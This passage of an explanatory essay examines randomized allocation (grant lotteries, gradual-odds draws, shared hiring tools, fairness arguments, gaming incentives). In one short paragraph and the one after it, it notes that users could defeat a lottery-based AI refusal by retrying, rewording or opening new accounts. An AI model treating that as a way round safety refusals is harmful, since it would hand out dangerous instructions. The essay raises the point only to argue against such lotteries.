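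Goldberg and colleagues also show that a lottery can have hard thresholds. The SNSF's rule would have put about 13 of 353 project proposals from 2020 into a draw, each with a 54% chance of funding. A tiny change in one proposal's range could move its chance from 0 to 54%, or from 54% to 100%. Each of these two jumps is about half as large as the single jump at an ordinary cutoff.

The line can also move. In a constructed example with ten proposals and three grants, the third-ranked proposal sets the line. If its estimate falls very slightly, the SNSF's rule switches from funding the top three outright to drawing three from all ten, because every proposal's range then includes the line. Adding a grant can also lower an applicant's chances. On the real 2020 data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 lowered some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%, presumably because more proposals were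 close to the new line.

MERIT prevents a switch as extreme as the one in the ten-proposal example, though more money can still lower an applicant's chance. It can also give proposals in the same draw different chances, which ranged from 16% to 83% in one test on conference papers. It would have changed little for the Swiss grants, where about 12 proposals would have entered the draw, each with a 50% chance.

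### A gradual lottery in the applicant example

A lottery has no hard edges if the chance of selection rises gradually with the score. In the example with 100,000 applicants and a cutoff of 600, suppose the chance rises evenly from 0 at a reported score of 580 to 100% at 620. Between those scores,

chance of selection = (score − 580) ÷ 40

A one-point error now changes a person's chance by at most 2.5 percentage points instead of reversing the outcome.

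The price is more wrong outcomes. This lottery has the same effect as adding a second random error, anywhere from −20 to +20 points, to every score and then applying the cutoff of 600. The scoring error alone has an average size of about 8 points, and the two together average about 12.5. By the flip formula, the number of outcomes that differ from those of an error-free cutoff is

100,000 × 0.00242 × 12.5 ≈ 3,000

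compared with about 1,930 without the lottery.

| Rule | Outcomes that differ from an error-free cutoff | Largest effect of a one-point error on a person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 600 | about 1,930 | 100 percentage points |
| Chance rises evenly from 590 to 610 | about 2,240 | 5 |
| Chance rises evenly from 580 to 620 | about 3,000 | 2.5 |
| Equal 50% chance from 590 to 610 | about 2,820 | 50 |
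| Equal 50% chance from 580 to 620 | about 4,880 | 50 |

For a lottery range of a given width, equal odds do worse on both measures than odds that rise gradually with the score. An institution that can rank the people in its lottery at all should therefore give those with higher scores better odds.

A lottery spreads errors over more people without removing them, and it lowers the quality of the group selected. Scoring error alone loses about 1.5% of the benefit of perfect selection, and the wider gradual lottery raises that loss to about 3.4%. By comparison, the ten-point review band with perfect reviewers left only about 400 wrong outcomes. When a good second check is available and affordable, it is the better remedy.

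For people near the cutoff, scoring error already works somewhat like a lottery. Heyard and colleagues quote an earlier description of grant funding as "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". A deliberate draw has known odds and gives people with the same score the same chance, whereas a model's errors may benefit the same people every time.

### Places for unemployed people

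Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, tested lotteries on records of 78,294 people who were unemployed in Switzerland in 2003 and received no job assistance. Their hypothetical programme had places for a quarter of the people it considered and aimed to reach those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. They measured utility as the share of selected people who belonged to that group. Strict ranking reached 63.3% on average across three types of model, while a purely random choice would reach 44%, the group's share of everyone in the data.

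One lottery gave half the places to the top-ranked eighth of people and filled the other half at random from the next quarter. This lowered utility by only about 0.8%, which is at most about 4% of the model's advantage over random choice. The loss was small because people near the cutoff had similar predicted risks and the predictions weren't very accurate.

Jain and colleagues also used disagreement between models to decide who should enter the lottery. They trained 11 versions of each model, each on half of the training data. People got a place outright if all 11 versions put them in the top quarter. If only some versions did, they entered the lottery, with better odds the more versions had chosen them. The researchers then compared this with a lottery that had the same number of places and entrants, but whose entrants were chosen for being near the cutoff.

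| Model | Places in the draw | Utility, strict ranking | Utility, lottery near the line | Utility, lottery guided by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 58.9% | 61.5% |

With the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, using disagreement cut the loss from 0.6 percentage points to 0.2. The single decision tree was so unstable that nearly three-quarters of the places went into the draw, and both lotteries led to larger losses.

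Selecting people for the lottery by disagreement between model versions did not always work better than selecting them by closeness to the cutoff. When the programme had places for only a tenth of people, the decision tree's versions disagreed so much that 97% of the places were allocated by lottery. Utility was 64.6%, compared with 68.3% for a lottery among people near the cutoff and 69.5% for strict ranking.

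None of these figures measures whether the programme would help. A person likely to stay unemployed for a year wouldn't necessarily benefit from a training course.

### People whom every institution rejects

Lotteries help more when many institutions judge the same people. Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, use the same vendor's hiring tools. If ten employers share one set of scores and a cutoff of 600, an applicant with a score of 599 gets ten rejections. Under the gradual lottery from 580 to 620, she would have a 47.5% chance of acceptance at each employer. If the draws are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.525¹⁰, or less than 0.2%. The chance of ten rejections is 26% for an applicant with a score of 585 and still 100% for one with a score of 579.

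The researchers simulated 1,000 people and up to four decision-makers, each with slightly different estimates of how strong each person's case was. Each decision-maker could accept a quarter of the people. With three or four decision-makers, accepting a 2% loss of expected utility cut the share of people whom they all rejected by more than 20%.

It is easier to see why if three decision-makers have identical scores. Under strict ranking they all choose the same quarter, and 75% of people get nothing from anyone. Suppose each instead gives half its places to the top eighth and draws the rest from the next quarter with equal odds. A person in that quarter has a 50% chance in each draw and a 12.5% chance of losing all three. The share rejected by everyone is then

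62.5% + 25% × 12.5% ≈ 65.6%

which is about an eighth lower than 75%. More decision-makers couldn't push it below 62.5%, because people further down the ranking never enter a draw. A cut of more than 20% therefore seems to need a wider lottery. The researchers' figure is the best result they found at that cost among lotteries of different widths.

These lotteries leave the number of places the same, so more people get one acceptance only because fewer people get several. Having fewer people with several acceptances matters little if the places are jobs and each person can take only one. The draws also have to be independent, because if the vendor made one draw and sent the result to all ten employers, the same applicants would lose everywhere.

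### The argument from fairness

Accepting a lower-scoring applicant by lot is easier to defend if that applicant was owed a chance. Jain and colleagues take their argument for this from the philosopher John Broome's paper *Fairness* (1990). It has four steps:

1. Some people have a claim to a scarce good, which means that fairness to them is a reason to give it to them, whatever would produce the most benefit overall. A claim can come from need, merit or desert.
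2. If two people have equal claims and only one can have the good, each should get an equal chance.
3. If one claim is only slightly weaker, it would be implausible for that person's chance to drop from a half to nothing.
4. The chance of getting the good should therefore rise with the strength of the claim. People who lose the draw have at least had their claims recognised.

Someone who cares only about total benefit will reject the idea of claims from the start. They would always give a donated kidney to a patient with a 51% chance of surviving with it over a patient with a 49% chance.

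The philosopher Brad Hooker accepted that fairness matters but objected to weighted lotteries. If one person will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger, a lottery weighted by their claims gives the second person some chance of getting it, and Hooker thought it would be very unfair if they won. Jain and colleagues illustrate the objection with two patients whose chances of survival are 99% and 1%.

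Weighting the lottery by survival chances lowers the expected survival rate by about one percentage point in that case, and by the same amount when the chances are 51% and 49%. The average loss therefore can't explain why the first lottery seems so much worse. It seems worse because, when the weaker claim wins, the kidney goes to a patient it will almost certainly fail to save, and a patient who would almost certainly have lived with it gets nothing.

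A partial lottery avoids Hooker's problem by leaving very strong and very weak claims out of the draw. Its designers must then decide how close two claims must be to enter the same draw, and giving equal odds to every claim in the draw brings back a hard edge at its boundary. Odds that rise gradually with the strength of a claim handle both Hooker's problem and the hard edge fairly well, because a claim far above the cutoff wins outright and a claim just inside the draw has almost the same chance as one just outside.

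Computer scientists have reached a similar conclusion without the idea of a claim. In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed that people who are similar in the relevant ways should have similar probabilities of each outcome (described in Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer, *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference*, 2022). A hard cutoff can't satisfy this, because two people with almost identical scores can have probabilities of 0% and 100%. The gradual lottery can, but someone still has to decide which differences between people are relevant and how much they count.

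Both arguments concern people's chances before the draw. After the draw, two nearly identical applicants can still get opposite outcomes. If having had a chance is of no value to the applicant who loses, the lottery has only changed the reason for the rejection.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the unemployment study, and Deborah Hellman base their case for randomizing on repeated exclusion. One employer's arbitrary rejection may not wrong an applicant much, because other employers may decide differently. If most employers in a field use the same system, one arbitrary judgment can keep the applicant out of all of them. On this view, the case for randomizing depends on how many employers share a system, so a small firm with its own methods has little reason to do it.

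### When a sharp difference may be justified

Bambauer and colleagues are less sure that similar people should always get similar treatment. They imagine two unemployed neighbours, Alex and Barbara, arrested on the same day for the same nonviolent crime. Alex moved into her home seven months ago and Barbara a month later. A real risk tool from Ohio gives each of them two points for being unemployed and Barbara a third for having moved within the past six months. Alex is therefore low risk (0 to 2 points) and Barbara is medium risk (3 to 5). Under a California law that never took effect, Alex would generally have gone free before her first hearing, while the authorities could have detained Barbara.

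A month's difference in Barbara's moving date matters here because it crosses two cutoffs in a row. It adds a point, and that point changes her category.

If such a jump comes from an inaccurate model, such as one that fits accidents in its training data, Bambauer and colleagues think developers should remove it. If the jump reflects a real difference, they think the decision depends on balancing accuracy, equality and proportion. Smoothing it away can be unfair too. Suppose 20% of defendants who moved in the past six months miss their court date, compared with 10% of everyone else. A smoothed model might give Alex a risk of 14% instead of 10%, raising her score because of other people's behaviour. Bambauer and colleagues recommend looking for these jumps and investigating them rather than removing them automatically.

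This is a good defence of a sharp difference in prediction, but a weaker one of a sharp difference in treatment. Even if Barbara's risk were really 20% and Alex's 10%, both would probably come to court, and jail is very different from release. Drawing lots wouldn't make Barbara's detention any better justified, though a hearing on her own circumstances might.

Sharp cutoffs are easier to defend when the measurement is exact. There is no score error to allow for when an application arrives a minute late. A fixed deadline also lets everyone plan, and a lottery for late applications would take away that certainty.

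### Where a lottery doesn't fit

Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal. Defendants don't compete for a limited number of acquittals, and each is entitled to a judgment on the evidence in their own case. When the evidence leaves doubt, the usual legal answer is to acquit, which treats all doubtful cases alike.

Lotteries are a bad fit for dangerous requests to AI models for different reasons. A company can answer every harmless request, so nobody needs a lottery to ration answers, and nobody has a claim to instructions for a weapon. A user can also keep asking until the draw goes their way. Repeated age checks have the same weakness, as would any lottery that people can enter without limit.

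Retrying does less harm when the number of places is fixed. If rejected researchers enter next year's grant lottery, the funder still awards the same number of grants.

An institution can stop people from retrying until they win by drawing once for each person and keeping the result. In the applicant example, it would give each person a secret cutoff, chosen at random between 580 and 620, and use it every time they apply. If the institution then rescored everyone, about 2,730 outcomes would change, the same number as with a single cutoff for all. With a new draw each time, about 4,200 would change.

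Keeping the draw works only if the institution can recognise the same case when it comes back. A university can attach the draw to a person, but a chatbot user can get a new draw by rewording the request, or by opening another account if the draw is attached to the account. Keeping the draw can also conflict with the remedy for repeated exclusion, so one employer should keep its draw when the same person reapplies for the same job, but different employers should each make their own.

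### How chance affects gaming

A hard cutoff gives people just below it a strong reason to raise their scores, even in ways that don't make them more qualified. Suppose a place is worth 100 units of effort to every applicant, scores are exact, and coaching raises a score by one point for every 3 units of effort without making the applicant more qualified. With a cutoff of 600, coaching is worthwhile for anyone scoring between about 567 and 600, which is roughly 9,400 of the 100,000 applicants. Under the gradual lottery, each extra point adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a place, which is worth 2.5 units of effort. Since gaining that point takes 3 units, coaching isn't worthwhile for anyone.

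The result depends on the price of coaching. At 2 units a point, coaching is worth buying under both rules. About 15,000 applicants would buy it under the cutoff and 12,700 under the lottery, and the lottery group includes some with scores above 600 who were safe under the cutoff. A lottery therefore discourages gaming only if it is wide enough that an extra point is worth less than it costs.

Braverman and Garg (2020) studied this trade-off in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. They show that the best rule must include chance if the aim is to maximize accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste on changing their features. In many cases, the best rule makes the gain from any change too small to be worth the effort, so nobody changes their features.

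Braverman and Garg also point out that once people have stopped gaming their scores, the institution would get more accurate results by returning to a strict cutoff, so it may not keep its promise to randomize. Noisier scores don't depend on such a promise, and they find that noise can in some cases improve both accuracy and fairness when one group can change its features more easily than another. An institution would still need to know that it was in one of those cases before accepting noisier scores, since in the applicant example noise alone only adds mistakes.

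### Whether people accept a draw

*Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* reports that 63% of surveyed applicants to the New Zealand scheme considered random selection acceptable and 25% were against it. Applicants who had won by lot were more supportive, so some of the approval may have come from winning. Respondents also wanted a partial lottery, in which the funder first excludes ineligible applications and funds outstanding ones. According to a study that Wang cites, scientists in general reject a pure lottery but accept one after peer review has screened the applications.

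Swiss researchers have similar views. An evaluation by CultureBase, Different Angles and SIRIS Academic found that most applicants, external reviewers and panel members supported a draw at the funding line if the SNSF ran it well. Some panel members felt that leaving a decision to luck meant giving up their responsibility. The evaluation's surveys had response rates of only 17% to 25%, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

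Being open about the lottery probably helps. The SNSF tells applicants in advance that it may use random selection, and Goldberg and colleagues describe how it has drawn the winners from a glass jar in public. Losing applicants can see that nobody chose against them, which is harder to show when a panel has argued over a tenth of a point.

This evidence comes almost entirely from researchers, most of whom can apply again. People may feel differently about a draw for a medical treatment or a school place. Institutions have held such draws anyway, for places at public schools and medical schools and for COVID-19 treatments, as Jain and colleagues describe.
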